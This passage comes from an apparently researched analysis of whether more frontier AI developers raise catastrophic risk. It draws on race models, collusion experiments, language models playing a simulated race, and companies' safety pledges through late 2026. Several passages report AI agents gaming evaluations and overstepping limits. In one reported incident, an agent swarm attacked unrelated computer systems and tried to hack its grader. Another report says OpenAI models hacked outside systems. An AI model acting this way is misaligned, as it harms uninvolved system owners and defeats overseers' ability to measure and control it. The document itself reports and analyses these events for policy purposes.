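Polborn's result also assumes that newcomers are no more eager to win than the existing developers. The most eager developer sets the level of risk for everybody, and a larger field is more likely to include a very eager one. In the first example, where *w* was 0.1, the risk is 45 per cent if one of six developers values winning twice as much as the rest. That is more than two ordinary developers would create. Polborn's figures also describe the best available equilibrium. There is always another in which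 everyone gives up all restraint, because a developer that holds back alone loses ground without reducing the danger.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

A year later, Polborn and two other economists found that more firms do increase the danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, restraint takes resources, and when more firms split a fixed pool of them, the firms shift towards speed. This raises doom risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe if somebody achieves AGI.

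They also find a critical market size below which a firm expects to be better off if it achieves AGI. Above that size, a firm expects to be worse off but races anyway.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose success is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it, a rival's success is worth nothing, and doom is worth −300 to every firm. Achieving AGI is then worthwhile only if the risk of doom is below 25 per cent, or 100/(100 + 300). Suppose also that the risk is 15 per cent with two firms, 20 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

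| Firms | Doom risk | Expected value if a firm wins | Expected value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | +40 | −45 |
| 3 | 20% | +20 | −60 |
| 4 | 30% | −20 | −90 |

The critical number of firms in this model lies between three and four. All four firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0 to each. But if a firm expects a rival to build it anyway, winning (−20) is better than losing (−90). Dziuda, one of the three economists, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), "So, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The economists use this to explain why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation but keep building. A rule that binds all four firms could give them the outcome they prefer.

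*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) studies a similar trap and concludes that the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin. Large legal liability could in principle have that effect, although a company can't pay damages after a catastrophe that destroys it.

More resources per firm, such as computing power, always bring AGI sooner. In a small field they can also reduce doom risk, because firms spend some of them on safety, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this effect reverses at the critical size. A government that cut every developer's computing power could therefore make a field of three more dangerous but a field of ten safer. Whether today's field is above or below the critical size depends on how much developers value winning and how likely they think doom is, and nobody has measured either well enough to tell.

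The newcomer's identity also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve matters under some conditions, even though it adds a competitor. A firm that credibly commits to going slowly can also lead its rivals to slow down.

Gan is less optimistic about a lone cautious laboratory, especially when it has more rivals. In a nearly even race among *N* laboratories, rivals respond to one laboratory's small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a laboratory's business. That condition always holds with two laboratories. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the business, with four more than 8 times and with six more than 24 times. If the prize is worth less, rivals speed up because the slowdown has improved their chance of winning.

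If one of three laboratories makes a large cut in its research, down to the common-rule level, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of failure falls from 75 to 57 per cent, only about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares one company with two and shows that competition can also make companies wait when they would jointly gain by acting. In the model, each company can release its AI in the first period, or run limited trials (beta tests) and decide in the second whether to release it. A release reveals whether the technology is safe. If it isn't, the company can withdraw it, but the harm already done falls partly on the public.

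The first company to release gains a larger share of the market. This can lead both companies to release in the first period even when they would earn more in total if both waited, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Such a race is more likely when the two technologies are more similar, because if one product turns out to be safe, its rival's probably is too, so a company that waits can expect to face a strong competitor with a head start.

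The opposite problem, waiting too long, arises because a release gives the rival free information. Suppose a company that releases early expects to lose 10, and finding out whether the technology is safe is worth 7 to each of two companies. The information is worth 14 to them together, which is more than the expected loss, but neither will accept a loss of 10 to gain 7, so each waits for the other to release first.

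For a given first-mover advantage, the outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. At low risk the companies may race to the bottom, and at higher risk too few release early. At very high risk both wait, as they would if they coordinated. In the two-developer example with the 10 per cent chance of disaster, rushing also stopped being worthwhile once the danger was large enough.

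Waiting too long here means waiting longer than is best for the companies' joint profits, which isn't necessarily bad for everyone else. When a catastrophe would do very large harm to society, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best if nobody releases early, so for safety the race to the bottom is the more serious problem. In their model, a company can withdraw an unsafe product, so the model fits harmful but recoverable failures better than permanent loss of control.

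A company with no rivals can also release at the wrong time for society. Its interests match society's only if the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by its own liability, equals the benefit to customers divided by its own profit. Suppose a safe product would earn it 10 and be worth 20 to customers, while an unsafe one would do 100 of harm, of which it would pay 10. The first ratio is 9 (90/10) and the second is 2 (20/10), so the company has too much reason to release early. Gan's 6 per cent for a sole laboratory doesn't reflect this problem, because its benchmark counts only the laboratories' own value.

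Choi and colleagues consider at most two companies. More companies would probably strengthen both effects, since each would have more rivals to get ahead of and more releases to learn from. Their work therefore supports a difference between one developer and two but gives no reason to think six are worse than three.

### What stays constant when a developer joins

| Model | Held constant | Effect of going beyond two developers |
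|---|---|---|
| Gan, main version | Each laboratory's computing power, total hazard at a given speed | More speed and more risk, until research reaches its cap |
| Gan, second version | Each laboratory's computing power and its own hazard | Each slows after three, but total risk rises up to at least five |
| Polborn | Each developer's loss from a catastrophe, with danger set by the most reckless | Less risk, if winning is worth no more than avoiding catastrophe |
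| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | More speed and more risk |
| Choi and colleagues | Two companies at most | Not modelled |

The supply of computing power probably falls between a fixed amount per laboratory and a fixed total. In the short run, a new developer mostly takes chips that somebody else would have used, since one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the advanced ones. Over several years, having more developers could attract more investment and lead to more chip factories, which would increase the total.

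The effect of a developer leaving also depends on what happens to its chips. In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two removes one laboratory and all its chips. If two developers merged, the new company would keep both sets of chips and could reach each level of capability sooner for the same research share. If one closed, the companies that rent it chips would probably rent them to its rivals. Either way, the fall from 75 to 53 per cent overstates the benefit unless somebody also limits what the remaining developers do with the extra computing power.

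The danger, too, is unlikely to match any one model exactly. Polborn's rule fits a case in which every developer faces the same unknown limit, such as a capability level beyond which nobody can control the model. Adding up each developer's risk fits accidents with separate causes, such as a theft at one company and a faulty safety test at another. Developers probably face both kinds of danger. Having more developers clearly increases the danger from separate accidents, but its effect on the danger from a shared limit depends on how much the developers value winning and how reckless the most reckless one is.

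## Whether a few rivals restrain one another: theory and laboratory experiments

Most of the race models so far leave out that developers can respond to one another repeatedly. If each developer expects its rivals to speed up when it does, all of them may hold back. This is tacit cooperation, in which the expectation of retaliation sustains mutual restraint without an enforceable agreement. Economists have mostly studied it among firms that would all profit from high prices. In theory, quite large groups can cooperate this way, but in laboratory markets where firms can't communicate, two firms often do and four rarely do.

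### When cooperation pays

Suppose *n* equal firms sell the same product, and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. If all charge the same high price, they share a total profit of 100 a month. A firm that charges slightly less takes almost the whole 100 for a month. Its rivals then cut their prices too, and no firm makes a profit after that.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value a firm puts on a pound of profit next month compared with a pound now. A firm that keeps to the high price earns 100/*n* every month, which is worth 100/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or 100/(*n*(1 − δ)). A firm that undercuts earns 100 once. Cooperation therefore pays if

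1/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.83 for six and 0.99 for a hundred. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) explains that it rises because each firm's share of the joint profit shrinks as the number of firms grows, while the reward for cheating stays the same. In an AI race, careful development corresponds to keeping the price high, and rushing for the lead corresponds to undercutting.

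Impatience alone would rarely prevent cooperation. At the discount rate in Gan's model, 0.25 per cent a month, δ is 0.9975, high enough for 400 firms to cooperate. But δ also includes the chance that there will be a next month. If each month brings a 20 per cent chance that one developer wins for good, δ can't be higher than 0.8, and at most five firms can cooperate.

Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. If rivals take *T* months to notice cheating, the cheater collects the whole profit for *T* months, and the condition becomes δ*ᵀ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With a δ of 0.97, up to 33 firms could cooperate if they noticed cheating within a month. The limit falls to 11 if detection takes three months, five if it takes six months and three if it takes a year.

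False alarms similarly reduce the number of firms that can sustain cooperation. Suppose firms spot real cheating within a month, but each honest firm also has a 2 per cent chance every month of looking like a cheat and setting off a price war. With the same δ of 0.97, the limit falls from 33 firms to six. More firms mean more false alarms, so each firm expects cooperation to end sooner and has less to lose by cheating. Firms could end the price war after a while, but this milder punishment would also deter cheating less.

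If firms are unequal, each one's threshold is 1 minus its share of the joint profit, so the smallest firm is the most tempted to cheat. If the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 shared profits in proportion to that power, OpenAI's threshold would be 0.72 and SpaceXAI's 0.90, compared with 0.80 for five equal developers. SpaceXAI would be as hard to keep from cheating as a firm in a group of ten equal firms.

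That calculation assumes that even the smallest firm could serve the whole market. A developer with few chips couldn't, so it would gain less by cheating, but it would also be less able to punish a larger rival. Fonseca and Normann point to some models of firms with limited capacity in which adding firms makes cooperation easier.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A permanent price war is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are, because no firm gains by raising its price alone.

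### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh apply this kind of reasoning to AI in a paper published in September 2026, soon after several chief executives called for a slowdown. They model two firms that can change speed at any moment. The firms face a safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can cope with, that rises at a constant rate slower than the firms' full speed.

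Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's capability grows. The two firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold.

Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about half and cuts its rival's by just under a fifth. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half of full speed and that the risk is the same at any distance above it. The model then gives these results.

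| Yearly chance of disaster above the threshold | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Racing only |
| About 10% to 18% | Racing or pacing |
| Above about 18% | Pacing only |

Below 10 per cent, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so they have no restraint to sustain. Above 18 per cent, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium. A firm slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because a period of safety is worth more to it than the part of its lead it gives up.

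Between those levels, both firms are better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then agrees to pace, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader loses 1.5 per cent of the total value it would have had by racing throughout, which is a small loss but enough to make racing the better choice against such a rival.

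Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less speed by pacing. If the threshold in the example rose at 90 per cent of full speed instead of half, pacing would become possible at a yearly risk of about 2 per cent, and racing would stop being an equilibrium at about 4 per cent.

Restraint also has to begin early. During a pause, a firm's existing models stay dangerous until the threshold rises to their level. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the wait is so long that the leader prefers to keep racing. Pacing requires the leader to let the other firm catch up, which a real company might find hard to explain to its investors.

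### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can see a rival's model only when it is released, after a fixed delay. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can secretly race during the delay. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating firm keeps its lead and the extra profit that comes with it.

The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on how dangerous racing is. In the example above, with the threshold again rising at half of full speed and firms discounting future profits at 25 per cent a year, the formula gives the following limits.

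| Yearly chance of disaster above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 10.4% | 8 months |
| 11.3% | 17 months |
| 13.9% | 4 years |

When pacing is only slightly better than racing, a few months of secret racing are enough to end it. At a risk above 18 per cent, pacing can continue however long detection is delayed, because a developer that races undetected still puts too much of its own profit at risk.

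Fudenberg and Koh conclude that both firms could benefit from committing to reveal their progress before release, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories. They assume that a model creates no profit or danger until the firm releases it. This assumption probably understates the problem for developers that already use unreleased models in their own research.

The model has only two firms, so it can't show whether six would find restraint harder. Some of its logic suggests they would, since pacing fails if any firm races, a leader would have to wait for several followers, and more laboratories could hide progress. Experiments offer more direct evidence because researchers can vary the group's size.

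### Two are few and four are many

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, set up laboratory markets with two to five firms. Each firm chose how much to produce, and all could earn more if everyone produced less. Firms limited production more in two-firm markets than in four-firm markets, and more of the two-firm markets ended up colluding. Fonseca and Normann take the title to mean that collusion without communication is unlikely with more than three firms.

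More time helps two firms collude more than it helps four. In experiments lasting 1,200 rounds, many times the usual length, two-firm markets gradually became collusive, but no four-firm market did so permanently.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect of group size. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants. Tacit collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four, even when the firms were unequal. Earlier studies could not establish a difference between three firms and four. In *24*, an experiment in which two, three or four firms set prices, average prices also fell as firms were added. The paper is named after the most common price in markets with more than two firms.

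Fonseca and Normann tested how much communication helps rivals restrain one another. In a laboratory at the University of Exeter, 168 students played firms in groups of two, four, six or eight. Each round, every student chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price supplied all 300 customers. Most groups played a first phase without communicating and a second with one minute of text chat before each round. They could make promises in the chat but had no way to enforce them.

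| Firms | Threshold for δ | Average price in silence | Average price with chat | Chance of returning to a price of 100 in the round after a price below 99, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 1% |

After the twentieth round, each round had a five in six chance of leading to another, equivalent to a δ of 0.83. In theory, groups of up to six could have kept prices high, but groups of eight could not. Silent groups of four and six were far worse at keeping prices high than the theory allows, while groups of eight that could chat were far better. At these sizes, whether firms could talk mattered much more than whether they met the theoretical condition.

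Chat raised the average price by 75 points in groups of four, compared with 43 in groups of two and 54 in groups of eight. Pairs had less to gain because they already did fairly well without chat. With only six markets of each size, the difference between two and four is borderline statistically significant. If the difference is real, a field of about four developers may have more to gain from talking than a field of two.

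Chat also kept prices higher after it ended. Six groups of four chatted in the first phase and played the second in silence, when their price averaged 67. Groups of four that had never chatted averaged 6. Practice alone didn't explain the difference, because other groups that played both phases in silence never averaged more than about 6.

Even when they could chat, groups had difficulty recovering from a breakdown. After a round when the price fell below 99, groups of two returned to 100 in the next round about a fifth of the time, and groups of eight almost never did. Larger groups are therefore more likely to stay in a price war once one has started.

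### Doubt about the others

In these price experiments, larger groups had both a greater temptation to cheat and more members who might cheat. Martinez-Martinez and Normann's *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (2025) separated these two effects by keeping the temptation the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the basic version of the game, each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. The textbook threshold was therefore 0.50 for every group size.

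The 142 participants played 21 games in changing groups. A game lasted a minute on average, and players could change their choice at any moment. Among those who could only cooperate or defect, the cooperation rate fell from 57 per cent in groups of two to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Groups of four or more almost never reached full cooperation.

Groups of three did badly at first but learned to cooperate, and their cooperation rate was 45 percentage points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven. The rate rose by 29 points in groups of two and didn't rise in groups of four or more.

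Martinez-Martinez and Normann attribute the effect of group size to doubt about what the others will do. Suppose each player thinks every other player is 50 per cent likely to cooperate, and one defection ends cooperation for good. The chance that all the others cooperate is 50 per cent in a group of two, 25 per cent in a group of three and 0.4 per cent in a group of nine. Cooperation is then the better bet only above a higher threshold:

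δ\* = 2/(2 + (1/2)*ⁿ*⁻²)

| Players | Threshold without doubt | Threshold with each other player 50% likely to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.996 |

The discount factor in the experiment was 0.998, so on this calculation cooperating was the better choice even in groups of nine. Most people in large groups still defected, perhaps because they were even more pessimistic about the others. This supports the view that an agreement among developers depends heavily on each one's confidence in the rest. Confidence may also explain why chat helped so much in the Exeter experiment, since chat didn't change anyone's payoffs.

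About half the participants could also choose any level between full cooperation and full defection, and they cooperated much less. Developers can likewise speed up only slightly, so rivals that do this may be harder to restrain than suggested by the textbook condition, which covers only a choice between cooperating and cheating.

### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play companies in a technology race based on Han's original model. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The points for each round also favoured the unsafe choice.

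| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

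From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned the comparison between 60 and 90 per cent, and found no significant difference. They added the 10 per cent version later, and players chose unsafe development significantly more often in that version. A separate test of each player's appetite for gambling didn't predict unsafe choices.

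The maximum risk may have mattered so little partly because the rules made a small amount of cheating fairly safe at every risk level. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from being safe throughout and sharing the prize.

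Events during the race predicted players' choices better than the risk level did. The strongest predictor in the main analysis was the rival's last move, and the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival chose unsafe development. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, which Fernández Domingos and Han interpret as fear of falling behind.

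The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their planned tests had found nothing. In their most detailed analysis, being ahead made unsafe choices less likely after both players had chosen safety. That result was barely significant when they included each player's first move (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when they left it out (*p* = 0.113). In a separate analysis that let each pair have its own general level of risk-taking, even the effect of the rival's last move was borderline (*p* = 0.057).

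If people who fall behind take more risks, a larger field could be more dangerous because more developers would be behind the leader. This experiment can't test that idea because every race had two players.

### Language models in races of three to five

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues extended the game to larger groups by having language models play it. For races of three to five players, they used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, each playing against copies of itself. The results cover 180 races and 6,120 decisions.

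| Players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models made the most unsafe choices in races of four. But the difference between the models was far larger than any difference between group sizes, so the choice of model could easily hide a modest effect of adding competitors. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, group size and maximum risk, and no matching two-player races.

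Adding players also changed the payoffs. The players shared a benefit of 4 points each round, and a player lost 1 point for each safe choice. If everyone was safe, each player earned 1 point a round in a group of two, 0.33 in a group of three, 0 in a group of four and −0.2 in a group of five. The prompts also became longer. We therefore can't attribute a change in behaviour to the number of rivals alone.

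It is also unclear whether the two OpenAI models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. They didn't run this test on the OpenAI models, which may do better or worse.

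The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than group size. In separate runs, Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive was either very cautious or very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These races show how particular models responded to particular prompts and are very weak evidence about how companies would behave.

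People's behaviour also varied more than most of the models' did. In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time on average, while the averages for seven models ranged from 17 to 83 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 per cent, but reacted much less than people did to its rival's last move.

### From laboratory players to AI companies

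The market experiments are the best of this evidence on the effect of the number of competitors, because they vary that number directly and many had similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several that found more collusion in smaller groups. In one exception, managers played instead of students, and the difference in collusion between two firms and three was not statistically significant. People who run companies may therefore be less sensitive than students to a small change in the number of competitors.

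In *Tacit Collusion*, Engel (2015) reviewed more than 50 years of such experiments for their bearing on competition law, and cautioned that laboratory data are only analogous to behaviour in real markets. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that the European Commission's merger decisions fitted the same pattern as the experiments: only markets with two fairly equal firms seemed prone to tacit collusion. But merger decisions reflect how officials judge markets rather than how firms behave.

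Evidence from real cartels is less clear. Fonseca and Normann cite studies that found many cartels in industries with a large number of firms, and no simple link between concentration and collusion. They suggest this is partly because researchers see only the cartels that authorities catch. Two firms that can keep prices high without talking don't need the secret meetings that would expose them. The cartel record is also consistent with Fonseca and Normann's finding that fairly large groups can cooperate if they talk.

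AI developers have some advantages over the students. If cooperation fails, they have more to lose than a few pounds, since a catastrophe could destroy their businesses and kill the people who run them. Outsiders also have more reason to help them cooperate. Customers and governments want to break up price cartels, but many of them would benefit if developers took more care.

The developers' task is harder in other respects. Players in the laboratory saw every price at the end of each round, while developers can hide a model for months. Players could also start again after a price war. Developers might not be able to, because one that gained a decisive lead might never face retaliation, and a catastrophe would leave nobody to retaliate.

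A safety agreement also has to be more reliable than a price agreement. Even when they could chat, groups of six in the Exeter experiment had prices of 0 or 1 in 19 per cent of rounds. A price cartel that failed that often could still make a good profit, but developers who abandoned their restraint a fifth of the time could cause the disaster they were trying to avoid.

Three companies are closest to the best public model, and three is about the largest group size at which participants in laboratory experiments cooperated tacitly. If the field has five or seven developers, as looser counts suggest, they would probably need to talk openly or have a common rule in order to cooperate.

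Finally, these experiments had a fixed number of players. If the three leading developers slowed down together, the companies behind them could catch up and would then have to join the agreement.

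## What the leading developers have done under competition since 2023

Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, the number of developers within six months of the best model rose from one to about seven. Over those years the leading companies made public promises about safety, weakened some of them and signed several agreements with one another. We can treat this record as an observational study of competition in a small field. Most of the promises the companies weakened could have forced them to stop or wait, while the ones they added did little to slow them down.

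### Promises to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set safeguards for each level of model capability. The company said this would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards. Except in an extreme emergency, the promise did not depend on what other developers did.

In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Polborn's model relies on the same reasoning, that a developer can match the most reckless one without making things worse.

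OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025 in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests and safeguards dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and check that an adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

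Both companies named competition as a possible reason for lowering safeguards. Such a clause is easier to trigger when there are more developers, because one reckless rival is enough. However, the clause only permits a company to lower its safeguards, and a company with no such clause could lower them under the same pressure without telling anyone.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its new policy separates the steps it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and some of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

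Anthropic also cited the difficulty of measuring how dangerous a model is and a political climate hostile to regulation. It replaced the pledge with a promise to report regularly on the risks from its models. According to *TIME*, it would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition is hard to meet when one developer can overtake another within days, as happened that autumn.

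This is the strongest case for erosion in a small field. Anthropic, which had made caution its selling point, named its competitors as a reason for giving up its central promise, and it had only a handful of competitors. The practical loss is harder to judge, because Anthropic never announced a pause under the old policy. Keeping the promise could certainly have been expensive. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its rivals were hurrying out their own models, and it was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

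### Less time for testing

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch was stressful for its teams.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in March 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the change. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

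These reports come closest to comparing fields of different sizes, because OpenAI had no equal when it released GPT-4 but had several close rivals by 2025. But by then developers were also releasing models more often, so each was a smaller step from one they had already tested. Automated tests can also do in hours what used to take people weeks. Some of the reduction in testing time may therefore not have reduced safety, although a week of testing would probably miss an ability that takes two months to find.

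Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition may have contributed, but a sole developer in a hurry to earn money could ignore such warnings too.

### Early agreements

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks and to protect model weights from theft. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), 15 companies had joined by the end of 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

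*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent. Low scores may partly reflect secrecy, because describing defences in detail helps thieves.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is the nearest the industry has come to a joint promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that wants to continue can choose a high one.

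Even the duty to publish safety information led to disputes. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

Cooperation on technical matters has gone more smoothly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members have since agreed to warn one another about flaws in their models and about attackers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results. Such exchanges are easier among a few companies than among fifty, because each has fewer partners to trust with its secrets. They also barely slow the companies down, so their success is weak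 evidence about whether the same companies could agree to slow down.

### The September calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow their progress so that work on safety could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He did not want them to stop training models. He argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

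He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that assessed their performance. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Anthropic and other companies had experienced similar but milder incidents.

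Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The second and third depended on other companies and on governments.

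Within hours, rivals backed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk's whole response was "Dario is right". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. By the end of the day, the leaders of the three developers closest to the frontier had all endorsed a slower pace, which would be hard to imagine if there were fifty developers.

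Their statements fit two different theories. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes possible when the danger is high enough, and Amodei's reasons for acting now suggest that the danger has risen. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead predict that company leaders trapped in a race will ask for a rule that binds everyone while they keep building. Both theories predict public support for a common limit, but they differ on what developers do without one.

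The executives' audience also included computer scientists and their own staff. A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Endorsing a slowdown may have helped the companies keep their staff, and it required no immediate sacrifice. Musk signed a call for a six-month pause in March 2023 and announced xAI that July.

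### Amodei's November plan

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his proposal into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, these limits would also apply to its rivals.

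Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he thought would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also defended what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practices pressure others to match them. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. He writes that those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

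If he is right, competition for staff can improve safety, and this couldn't happen with a sole developer because candidates would have nowhere else to go. OpenAI's conduct offers some support. In mid-November, two months after Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to do similar work. But both companies had by then also promised the White House that outsiders would audit them, so the race to the top is only one possible explanation. A company also gives up much less by copying a rival's use of evaluators than it would by copying a rival's three-month delay.

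### The White House accord and the Paris Call

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

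1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems without permission.
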